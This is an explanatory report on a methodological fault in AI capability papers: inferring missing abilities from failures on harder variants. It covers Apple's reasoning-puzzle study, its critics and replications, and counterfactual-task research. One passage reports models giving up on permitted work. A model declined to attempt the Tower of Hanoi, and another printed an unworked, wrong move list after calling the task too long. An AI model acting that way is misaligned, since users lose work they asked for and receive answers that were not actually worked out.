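# When a harder test is used to deny an easier ability: a methodological fault in AI capability papers

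## How a failed test becomes a claim about ability

Capability evaluation is the study of what AI systems can and cannot do. Researchers usually give a system a set of problems, count the correct answers and draw a conclusion about a more general ability, such as planning, arithmetic or reasoning by analogy. In a recurring pattern, they take a task that people commonly accept as a sign of the ability, make it harder, and conclude from the system's failure on the harder version that it lacks the ability. The failure may be real and worth knowing about, but the harder version usually requires several things besides the ability in question, and a system that lacks any one of them will fail it too.

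### The systems and the tests

The papers at issue mostly concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings come from training on examples, and it continues text. The most common design is trained to predict the next word in a sequence, as Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. The prompt is the text that a user or experimenter supplies. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

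A model can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. A model that must answer at once can do only a limited amount of computation, which is too little for many step-by-step problems. Each extra token it writes adds computation. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write long chains of thought. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. Experimenters can cap the length of a chain of thought, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that the same model can fail a problem under a low cap and solve it under a higher one.

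### From a task to a verdict in four steps

In this report, the target ability is the ability a paper makes a claim about. The original task is the task usually taken to show that ability, and the variant is the altered version the paper tests. An auxiliary demand is anything a test requires besides the target ability, such as counting, remembering, writing at length or keeping to a strict answer format.

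1. Researchers choose an original task that most people would accept as a sign of the target ability.
2. They test a harder variant. They may lengthen the task, as Apple researchers did with disc-moving puzzles in 2025, change its rules or symbols, add irrelevant material, or restrict the form of the answer.
3. They report the model's score with nothing to set it against: no people who took the same items under comparable conditions, and no smaller, larger, older or newer models.
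4. They conclude that the model lacks the target ability.

In an invented classroom example of the same fault, a teacher wants to know whether Maya, who is nine, can multiply. She gets nineteen out of twenty on a written sheet of problems such as 14 × 6. The teacher then makes the test harder. He turns each problem into a price, reads it aloud once, allows no paper, and accepts answers only in pounds and pence. Maya gets ten out of twenty, which is below the pass mark, and he writes in her school report that she cannot multiply.

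He has not given the dictated test to Maya's classmates, so he does not know whether any nine-year-old gets more than ten. Nor has he given it to pupils two years older, whose scores might show that the difficulty fades with age. If the whole class scored about ten on the dictated test but did well on paper, he would naturally conclude that dictated prices test more than multiplication. He found that Maya has trouble multiplying dictated prices in her head, which is not what he wrote. That finding may still matter a good deal if he plans to put her in charge of the till at the school fair.

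When a test has no human scores for comparison, critics can easily assume that people would make no mistakes. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring a nonhuman system against an inflated conception of human competence. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people samples from nine benchmarks, and the participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average. This result is a reason not to assume a perfect human score by default, but it is little guide to how people would do on arithmetic or logic puzzles, because the benchmarks deal largely in matters of judgment, such as irony, dark humour and moral permissibility.

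### Performance and competence

The mistake in Maya's school report is to confuse competence with performance, which linguists and psychologists have long distinguished. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, and performance is what the system does when asked to use that knowledge. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics in 1965, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates it. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" or lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because their attention or working memory fails, even though they know how English verbs and clauses work. An English speaker who has never learned Mandarin can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they lack the knowledge itself.

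Developmental psychologists turned the distinction into a method because young children fail so many tests. In Jean Piaget's number conservation task, an experimenter shows a child two equal rows of checkers, spreads one row out, and asks whether the rows still contain the same number. Children of five and under do badly, while those of seven or eight answer much as adults do. Gelman's (1978) review, *Cognitive Development*, presented evidence that preschoolers have more cognitive capacity than traditional accounts suggested. Similarly, infants have poor control of their hands, so dropping their toys may not mean they don't know that unsupported objects fall. When experimenters use a test that doesn't require the hands, and show infants an object floating in mid-air, the infants stare at it measurably longer than at an object resting on a surface.

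Explaining a failure as "mere performance" implies that the success should appear once the obstacle is removed. Without that test, any failure could be explained away, and none would count as evidence that an ability is missing. Sometimes the obstacle is removed and the success still does not appear. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to talk, which could be blamed on the vocal tract, so a team of researchers had human carers raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and teach him American Sign Language. Nim learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. The experiment strengthened the negative conclusion about chimpanzees and language because it ruled out the best alternative explanation.

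Firestone argues that people who compare humans with machines should meet the same standard. He calls a comparison "species-fair" if success or failure does not depend on constraints that apply to only one side. He draws three guidelines from research on image recognition.

The first approach is to give machines human limits. Engineers had found that changes too small for people to see could make a network misclassify a picture, and some took this as proof of an astonishing difference between human and machine vision. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of their networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. To make these networks classify a cat as a dog, they had to add features that also looked doglike to people, and people who were briefly shown the altered picture tended to say "dog".

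The second guideline is to test humans under the same limits as machines. Networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as objects such as a crossword puzzle. This seems less bizarre given that a network must pick from a fixed list and cannot answer "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone showed people the same images with a short list of the network's labels, people chose the network's label more often than chance would predict.

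The third is to adapt the task to each side when treating both the same would be unfair. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the patch is below a critical size. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually, and the researchers inferred a fundamental difference. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Christina Funke's group used networks to choose the patches, the networks showed the same sharp drop.

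Firestone does not use these cases to excuse every machine failure. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, the standard image-recognition design of the time, to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considers whether the comparison was unfair to the networks. Human limits cannot explain the gap, because people did better. Both sides chose between the same two labels, the images did not evidently favour human eyes, and ducklings, pigeons and insects manage similar tasks. He therefore accepts the failure as deep for those networks, while allowing that another test might yet reveal the ability. The depth of the failure is still open to argument, because Funke, Borowski and colleagues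 (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback connections, which earlier researchers had thought essential for this sort of visual reasoning, might not be necessary.

Millière and Rathkopf apply the argument to language models, restating the distinction without the word "knowledge". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a student who knows the material but panics performs badly despite being competent. They observe that researchers who study language models watch for the first problem but almost never consider the second. They call this auxiliary oversight, the tendency to assume that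 failure on a test of some ability always means that the ability is missing.

There are at least three reasons a model can fail a test of an ability it has. The most familiar is that the task also demands something besides that ability. A cap on computation, such as a short limit on the chain of thought, can also cause failure, whatever the task. The least obvious reason is interference inside the network. In small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock), a general method for adding had already formed while memorised answers were still spoiling the results on new problems. Scores on new problems rose once further training had removed the memorised answers.

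### How demands multiply

A little arithmetic shows how much a few modest demands can cost. Suppose that a correct answer requires the target ability and two auxiliary demands, and that success on each is independent of success on the others. Then the probabilities multiply:

P(correct) = P(target ability) × P(first demand) × P(second demand)

Maya multiplies correctly 95% of the time, gives her answer in pounds and pence as required 90% of the time, and remembers the dictated numbers 60% of the time. Her expected score is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.513, or about ten out of twenty. Her classmate Tom multiplies correctly 60% of the time, uses the required form 90% of the time, and remembers the numbers 95% of the time, so his expected score is the same. A teacher who has only the dictated test cannot tell which child needs help with multiplication.

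If a correct answer requires the multiplication to be right, a child's success rate at multiplying must be at least as high as her score. With a score of 0.51, that rate could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1. Claiming that an ability is absent requires an upper bound, which the score alone doesn't provide. Even a score of zero doesn't provide one, because a single demand that the test-taker can never meet, such as an answer longer than a model's output limit, makes the whole product zero. To get an upper bound, the tester has to measure the other factors separately. If he knows that a child meets the other two demands at rates of 0.90 and 0.60, he can divide her score of 0.513 by their product, 0.54, and recover a multiplication rate of 0.95.

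Psychometricians, who measure mental abilities, have used models like this for decades; Whitely (1980) published one in *Multicomponent latent trait models for ability tests*. The usual alternative is a compensatory model, in which strength in one component makes up for weakness in another. A later account, *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models*, explains that a compensatory model is wrong for a task with successive stages because skill at the later stages cannot correct an answer that has already gone wrong. In its version, each factor is the chance of getting one stage right given that the previous stage was right.

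The assumption of independence is often false. Failures may cluster on the same items, because long numbers are hard both to remember and to multiply. Maya's separate failure rates are 5%, 10% and 40%. If the failures never coincide, they add up to 55% and she scores 0.45; if the smaller ones always fall on items she would have missed anyway, she scores 0.60. The product, 0.51, lies within that range. Components may also draw on the same limited resource. A child straining to hold two numbers in mind may multiply less reliably than she does on paper, in which case the 0.95 from the written sheet no longer applies and the product overestimates her score. Finally, a test-taker who can guess from a short list of options, or check an answer and repair it, can succeed even though one component failed. The score on the whole task is then no longer a reliable lower bound on the success rate for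 each component.

The effect of a demand also varies between test-takers. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that extra demands generally hurt smaller and less trained models more. The factor of 0.60 therefore applies only to a particular test-taker on a particular test, and a researcher who measures it on one model cannot assume it holds for another.

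### Why harder tests are still worth giving

Hard variants are useful because they show where a system breaks. Anyone who means to rely on the system needs to know this, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the model lacked the target ability or failed to meet an auxiliary demand. Altering a familiar puzzle is also a sensible way to check whether a model has only memorised the answers. The fault is to conclude from failure on a variant that the model lacks the target ability, which is one form of what the AI researcher Samuel Bowman calls underclaiming.

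A test can also be hard in more than one way. Hu and Frank use arithmetic as an example. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, so a failure there is direct evidence of how far the ability extends. Word problems or pictures change the auxiliary demands but not the difficulty of the arithmetic. Hu and Frank call a test with fewer such demands "purer" rather than more lenient, because it may be just as difficult and still measure the ability better. They admit that their notion of a demand is informal, and some cases will be disputable. For example, whether keeping track of one's place in a long calculation is part of arithmetic or an auxiliary demand depends on what the researcher meant by arithmetic. If a paper doesn't define the ability it tests, its result is hard to interpret.

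Sometimes children who fail a hard test do lack the ability in question. Some developmental psychologists argued that young children understand counting earlier than certain experiments suggested, and that those experiments had demanded too much of fragile skills. *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre, 2005) tested this by giving two-, three- and four-year-olds both the easy tasks that had supported this view and the hard ones that had counted against it. With a few exceptions, the children who failed the hard tasks also failed the easy ones. The objection about excessive demands was reasonable but wrong for most of these children, and the hard tasks alone could not have shown that.

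## Making the task longer

The simplest way to make a task harder is to ask for more of it. Suppose Maya's teacher gives her twenty written multiplications and passes her only if every answer is right. If she has her usual 95% chance of getting each problem right, she will pass about 36% of the time. With a hundred problems, she will pass less than 1% of the time, even though she multiplies as well as before.

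The best-known test of this kind on language models comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that an experimenter can enlarge one piece at a time. The preprint appeared in June 2025 and drew many objections. In November, a revision dropped some of the tests and responded to critics in an appendix.

### Apple's four puzzles

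The team chose puzzles over the usual mathematics benchmarks because the benchmark problems may have been in the models' training data, and because a simulator can check every move in a puzzle.

- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, largest at the bottom. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them. The two colours must change places, moving only forward, by sliding into the space or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
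- **River Crossing.** Several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, which cannot travel empty. No actor may be in the company of someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a target order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The main comparisons used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its extended chain of thought, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and standard model V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A model had to print its whole list of moves, which the simulator then played through. The attempt failed if any move was illegal.

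On small puzzles the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones both kinds fell to zero or close to it. In the Tower of Hanoi the fall began at seven or eight disks. It came at four checkers of each colour (24 moves) in Checker Jumping, and mostly at three pairs (11 moves) in River Crossing. The reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought once the puzzles passed a certain size, although they had tokens left. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

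Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "still fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers". The preprint's abstract refers to "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities". They left out "crucial" and "true" in the version published in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

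A score of zero on 25 attempts does not rule out a modest rate of success. A model that solves a puzzle 11% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 25.

### How small errors add up

To move a tower of *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 disks onto the spare peg, moves the largest disk across, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^*n* − 1 moves.

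Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of a perfect run of *t* moves is *p*^*t*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the horizon length, the number of steps that a model can complete without error at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*^*t* equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives

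*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a success rate of 50%, a model with *p* = 0.99 has a horizon of 69 steps, and one with *p* = 0.999 has a horizon of 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer. On a test of single steps, the two models would score almost the same.

The table applies this to the Tower of Hanoi. A move in the required format, such as [1, 0, 2] and the comma after it, takes roughly ten tokens, though the exact number depends on how the model splits text.

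| Disks | Moves | Tokens to print the list once | Perfect runs at *p* = 0.99 | Perfect runs at *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.01% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A graph of success against the number of disks will look like a collapse even if nothing about the model changes. Each extra disk doubles the moves, which roughly squares the chance of a perfect run. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on one tower will manage about 81% with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. A sudden drop is therefore not evidence that the model has stopped reasoning at that point. Showing that would take other evidence, such as where the errors occur.

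### Room to print the answer

No model with a 64,000-token budget can print the 15-disk solution, which needs about five times as many tokens. The 12-disk solution fits if the model writes the list of moves only once. But the prompt also told models to write out the complete list for any solution they explored in their chain of thought, and two copies for twelve disks come to about 82,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues have since withdrawn every tower above twelve disks, but this estimate makes the 12-disk tower doubtful too.

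The output limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list takes up about 4% of the budget.

A rerun of the Hanoi test in June 2025 found an ordinary reason for the shorter chains of thought. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then printed a wrong list of moves without working through it. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, regularly declined to try the puzzle in the Claude chatbot app. Such a model has failed the test as set, and a user who needed the list would be right to complain. But its short chain of thought is poor evidence of a limit on how much it can reason, because it had stopped attempting the task.

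*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), the most widely shared reply to Apple, made the output limit its main argument but contained errors in the calculations. Its first author was listed as Claude Opus and its second was Alex Lawsen of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. They assumed that the format made a model print the whole sequence again at every step, so that the token count grew with the square of the number of moves. On that assumption, eight disks would take about 325,000 tokens, but DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of its attempts with a limit of 64,000. Opus and Lawsen also misapplied their own formula, calculating that 64,000 tokens would allow seven or eight disks when the formula allows six.

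In an explanation reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Lawsen said he had intended the piece as "obvious satire" and found that readers could not tell it from serious work. According to The Decoder, he called it a joke filled with errors and was surprised at how fast it spread. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared it to the Sokal hoax, in which a physicist got a nonsense article into a cultural-studies journal, and mocked the AI enthusiasts who had relied on Lawsen's piece.

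Two of its points are still worth keeping. The first is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The second is an experiment in which Opus and Lawsen asked four models for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but give no counts and admit that they ran too few trials. The recursive program for this puzzle is also so well known that a model could have reproduced it from its training data. The result suggests that the models could state the procedure for a tower that they could not have written out move by move. It doesn't show whether they could have devised the procedure, or carried it out reliably over a few hundred moves. Apple's critics also disputed its decision to bar tools from its tests.

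### Why six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three

The impossible River Crossing items are a separate fault. The proof that they are impossible is short, and it begins with where the agents are after each landing. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as his own agent, since otherwise he would be with other actors' agents without his own, so each bank holds only complete pairs.

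With six pairs, all six agents start on the near bank and must end on the far one. Three seats cannot carry six agents at once, so at some point there must be agents on both banks.

1. The crossing that begins this stage carries at most three agents, so at most three pairs can now be on the far bank.
2. Somebody must row back. If all the agents on the far bank return, the stage is undone. Otherwise only a complete pair can go, which leaves at most two pairs on the far bank and at least four on the near one.
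3. To finish the stage, the next crossing would have to take all the agents still on the near bank. There are at least four of them, and the boat holds three. The only other legal crossing takes one complete pair, which puts at most three pairs on the far bank and returns the party to step 2.

With five pairs, step 2 can leave exactly three agents on the near bank, and they fit in the boat. With a boat for four, any number of pairs can cross, because each round trip can take two pairs over and bring one pair back.

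Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, so from six pairs on they marked models as failing where no answer existed. They dropped these items from the revised paper, explaining that the puzzle changes character at six pairs, where a four-person boat becomes "optimal", though a larger boat is in fact required. The appendix also makes the fair point that the models had mostly failed by three pairs, a solvable puzzle of 11 crossings, so the result did not depend on the impossible ones.

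### Errors that come too early

The appendix's main answer to the output-limit objection is the position of the first wrong move. With ten disks the solution has 1,023 moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error typically came near move 100. With eight disks and 255 moves, it came near move 40, or near move 50 according to a later page of the appendix. At ten tokens a move, the model has printed only about 400 tokens of its answer by move 40. This rules out lack of room as the reason models failed at eight disks.

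We can use the same figures to test whether the models were making rare slips at a constant rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended chain of thought was nearly perfect on five disks. If "nearly perfect" means 95% over 31 moves, then *p* is the 31st root of 0.95, or about 0.9983. At that rate, the model should solve eight disks about 66% of the time, and in failed attempts the first error should come near move 119 on average. In the experiment, accuracy at eight disks was close to zero, and first errors came less than half as many moves in.

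A constant error rate also predicts that the first error should come at about the same point in any large tower. The reported positions are roughly 40 for eight disks, 100 for ten and below 50 for twelve. If these are averages over 25 attempts, chance would move each by about a fifth in either direction, too little to account for the differences. So the simple model in the table does not fit these data. It explains why success must fall steeply as towers grow, but the AI models did worse than it predicts, and something about a larger tower raised their error rate from early in the list of moves.

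Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign that the models apply algorithms inconsistently. The rerun offers another explanation for nine or more disks, because a model that prints a list without working it out will go wrong early. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations, and neither has been shown to hold at exactly eight disks.

Critics had also blamed sampling. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the model always takes the token it rates most probable. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 this way, and it failed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with normal sampling. In Blocks World it failed at four blocks, where normal sampling had given 44.1%. These runs show that random choice was not the main cause of the failures. They do not rule out accumulating errors,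 because a model whose most probable token is wrong once in a hundred moves will still get a long list of moves wrong. Since the output at temperature zero is nearly the same every time, repeated runs on one puzzle add little information.

The finding that supplying the algorithm did not help is weaker than it looks. The models probably already knew the recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi, so repeating it in the prompt would add little. The Apple team responded to this objection by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no benefit. But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping is a brute-force search, which tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to find the solution and write out many dead ends on the way, so the experiment did not reduce the task to carrying out prescribed steps.

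Apple's strongest reply is the three-pair River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong at about the fourth of 11 crossings. Neither the output limit nor a build-up of rare slips can explain a failure that early. Opus and Lawsen point out that the number of moves measures difficulty badly, because a simple rule fixes every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires searching among several options under constraints. They are right, but this hardly helps the defence, because a puzzle that needs search, if anything, tests planning more directly than one with a known routine, and these models failed it. In the rerun, the models also seemed to do much better when the prompt told the story in its traditional form, with jealous husbands or with missionaries and cannibals, which suggests that some of their successes came from memory.

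### A replication with one puzzle reversed

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council repeated the two most disputed puzzles with a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran ten trials for each setting and reused Apple's prompts with small changes.

For the Tower of Hanoi, they removed the need for long output. They gave the model the current position, asked for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the resulting position. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, which suggests that printing long lists was not the only problem. In a second arrangement, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory of the game. The copies did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks. They usually kept to the rules but moved disks back and forth without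 getting any nearer to the goal.

This is good evidence that the output limit doesn't fully explain the failures, and it comes from researchers who took the limit seriously. But the step-by-step version adds a difficulty, because a solver who receives a half-finished tower has to work out from the position of the disks which part of the routine comes next. A solver who writes the whole list at once can follow the routine from the beginning. The test still required all 255 moves to be right, so dividing it into pieces made each answer shorter but left the task just as long. The samples were also small, and ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

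The River Crossing results were the opposite. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, following the published rule that a boat for *k* people can carry any number of pairs across if *k* is at least 4, and at most 2*k* − 1 pairs otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person boat, the size used in Apple's three-pair puzzle. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs.

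The 100-pair result is less surprising than it sounds, because repeating one pattern, two pairs over and one pair back, solves the puzzle in 197 crossings. It does show that a 2025 reasoning model could follow a routine for nearly 200 moves and print all of them. The hardest case for the model was five pairs with a boat for three, because the party can get through only by sending exactly three agents over, bringing one pair back and then sending the last three agents, as the proof above shows. A solver that misses this sequence has no other way across. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say that puzzles with six or more pairs and the same boat have more solutions, but by their own rule these puzzles have none. The error does not affect their measurements, which show that the number of pairs is a poor guide to how hard a crossing puzzle is.

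### Carrying out a plan that somebody else supplies

The Apple study and the replication both leave open whether a model that fails a long puzzle chose the wrong steps or carried out the right steps badly. Sinha and colleagues call choosing the steps "planning" and carrying them out "execution", and they built a task that requires only execution.

The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn the experimenter names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The experimenter supplies both the knowledge and the plan, so the model only has to keep repeating these two steps.

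Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, answering without a chain of thought, were almost perfect on the first step, except for the smallest in each family. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on the first step.

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier answers that the model could see. When they made all of these correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text explained part of the decline. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further with each increase in errors. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.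 Very large models stayed accurate as the text grew longer if the earlier answers were correct, but mistakes still lowered their accuracy. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer these results as a way to settle the argument over the Apple paper. They think the models knew the right plan for the Tower of Hanoi, because the models followed it for many moves, and then made mistakes carrying it out. The models plausibly did know the plan, but self-conditioning doesn't explain the Apple failures well. The models that collapsed there included reasoning models, the kind that resisted self-conditioning. The Apple scoring also counted an attempt as failed at the first wrong move, before the answer contained any mistake that could lead to others.

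A further experiment measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while staying right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model managed more than six. With a chain of thought, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If errors came at a constant rate, GPT-5's figure would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

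Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both this experiment and the Spanish replication, so the two can be roughly compared. At a constant error rate, a model that completes 120 steps 80% of the time should complete 255 steps about 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently failed the eight-disk tower, which takes 255 moves. The tasks differ in many ways. For example, the numbers in a sum can be added in any order, whereas each disk move depends on the last. Still, the gap suggests that the tower was difficult partly because of its length and partly because the model had to find each next move.

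*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a later paper from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple itself, supports the same conclusion. Pushkin and Abbé gave newer models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping, and had them make each move in a separate request that showed only the current position. They recorded separately when a model picked the wrong move and when it picked the right move but wrote down the resulting position incorrectly.

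Most of the errors OpenAI's o4-mini made in the Tower of Hanoi were wrong choices of move, even though the prompt contained the strategy. Errors were rare and evenly spread, at no more than 8% on any step for towers of up to twelve disks. In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. On those steps, the model usually chose a correct move and then miscopied the board. When copying a long row of identical red checkers, o4-mini would leave one out, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. The puzzle is meant to test planning, so copying a row of thirteen identical letters is an auxiliary demand. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might remove the problem, but they did not test this.

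Where the errors fall determines whether repetition can correct them. Suppose a program repeatedly asks a model for the same move until one answer leads by three votes. If the model is right 92% of the time and its attempts are independent, voting raises its accuracy to more than 99.9%. If it is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake, voting lowers its accuracy to 23%. Pushkin and Abbé report that Meyerson and colleagues used this method in 2025 to solve the Tower of Hanoi in a million steps without an error. In Checker Jumping, the same method stalled on the few hard steps.

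Their own method has the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagree, and combines predictions made from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping with thirteen checkers of each colour, a puzzle of 195 moves, in 76% of runs. GPT-5.2 solved it with seventeen of each colour, or 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The reasoning models in the Apple study had collapsed at 24 moves. The newer results are not directly comparable with Apple's, because the newer models had the strategy in the prompt and a harness, the software around a model in a test, that divided the work and checked it. But they do show that the collapse at 24 moves was weak evidence of how far a somewhat later model could get on the same puzzle with this kind of help.

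### What a length test can establish

A length test measures how long a given model, with a given prompt and harness, can work without making a mistake. A firm that wants a model to make a thousand linked changes to its accounts without supervision needs that figure and can't get it from a short test.

Failure on a very long task is weak evidence that a model cannot plan, because any solver with a small error rate will fail if the task is long enough. The evidence is stronger when errors come earlier than the model's record on short tasks would predict, as they did at eight disks. Researchers still have to find out whether the model chose the wrong move, miscopied the position or gave up, and they cannot learn this from a single score for the finished list of moves. For the models that Apple tested, failure on the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 crossings, is better evidence of poor planning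 than failure on a tower of fifteen disks.

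## Changing the rules or symbols of a familiar task

Maya's teacher could also make her sums harder without making them longer, by asking her to add in base 9. Researchers call a familiar task with a changed rule or symbol system a counterfactual task. Ordinary sums, puzzles and alphabets appear many times in a language model's training data, so the model may answer the familiar version correctly from memory. The change is meant to prevent this.

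### Two explanations for the same drop

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) treats a task as a function that turns an input into an output under certain background conditions. For addition, the input is a pair of numbers, and one of the conditions is the number base. An ordinary benchmark varies only the input, while a counterfactual task varies the conditions. If a model has learned a general procedure, its performance should fall only slightly when the conditions change, but it should fall a lot if the model has stored answers or learned a procedure that works only under the usual conditions.

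A little algebra shows what else could cause a drop. Suppose a model recites a share *r* of the answers to the original task, always correctly, and works out the rest by a general procedure that succeeds with probability *g*. On the variant it has nothing to recite, so it must use the procedure every time, and it must also meet any new demand that the changed rule brings, which it does with probability *d*. Then

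original score = *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*

variant score = *g* × *d*

and the difference between them is *r*(1 − *g*) + *g*(1 − *d*). The first term comes from recitation and the second from the new demand.

Suppose the model scores 98% on the original task and 56% on the variant. It may have memorized about 95% of the original answers and have a general procedure that works only 56% of the time. Or it may have memorized none, have a procedure that works 98% of the time, and meet the new demand 57% of the time. Both explanations fit the scores equally well. To conclude that the model relied on memorized answers, a researcher has to assume that *d* is 1, meaning that the changed rule adds no new demand. Wu and colleagues state this assumption as a requirement that the two versions be similarly hard, and admit that they could not always meet it.

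### Adding in base 9

In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and each column counts nines where ordinary numbers count tens. The numeral 57 therefore means five nines and seven ones, or fifty-two. To add 57 and 26:

1. Add the ones. Seven and six make thirteen, which is one nine and four ones. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. Add the nines. Five, two and the carried 1 make eight. Write 8.

In base 9, 57 plus 26 is 84. The two numbers are 52 and 24 in base 10, and they add up to 76, which is eight nines and four. A solver who ignored the instruction to use base 9 and added in base 10 would write 83. Someone who understands why carrying works has to change only one number in the method, from ten to nine.

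Wu and colleagues gave models eleven tasks, one of which was two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In another, the models had to work with programs in "ThonPy", an invented language that is the same as Python except that it counts list positions from one instead of zero. In others, they had to give chord fingerings for a retuned guitar, judge whether chess openings were legal with the knights and bishops swapped, and draw objects upside down. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a version of Google's PaLM-2, all from 2023, with and without an instruction to think step by step.

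A model might fail only because it did not pick up the new rule, so "Reasoning or Reciting?" includes "counterfactual comprehension checks." The check for base 9 asked for the next whole number, which is 18 after 17 but 20 after 18. A model that carries at the right moments has at least picked up the rule.

GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, but it and the other models still did consistently and substantially worse on the variants. On most tasks the models stayed above random guessing. The largest drops, from near-perfect to near-zero in arithmetic, occurred where the model had also done less well on the comprehension check, so some of the drop may come from not understanding the instruction. Putting up to sixteen worked examples in the prompt narrowed GPT-4's gap on addition problems but did not close it.

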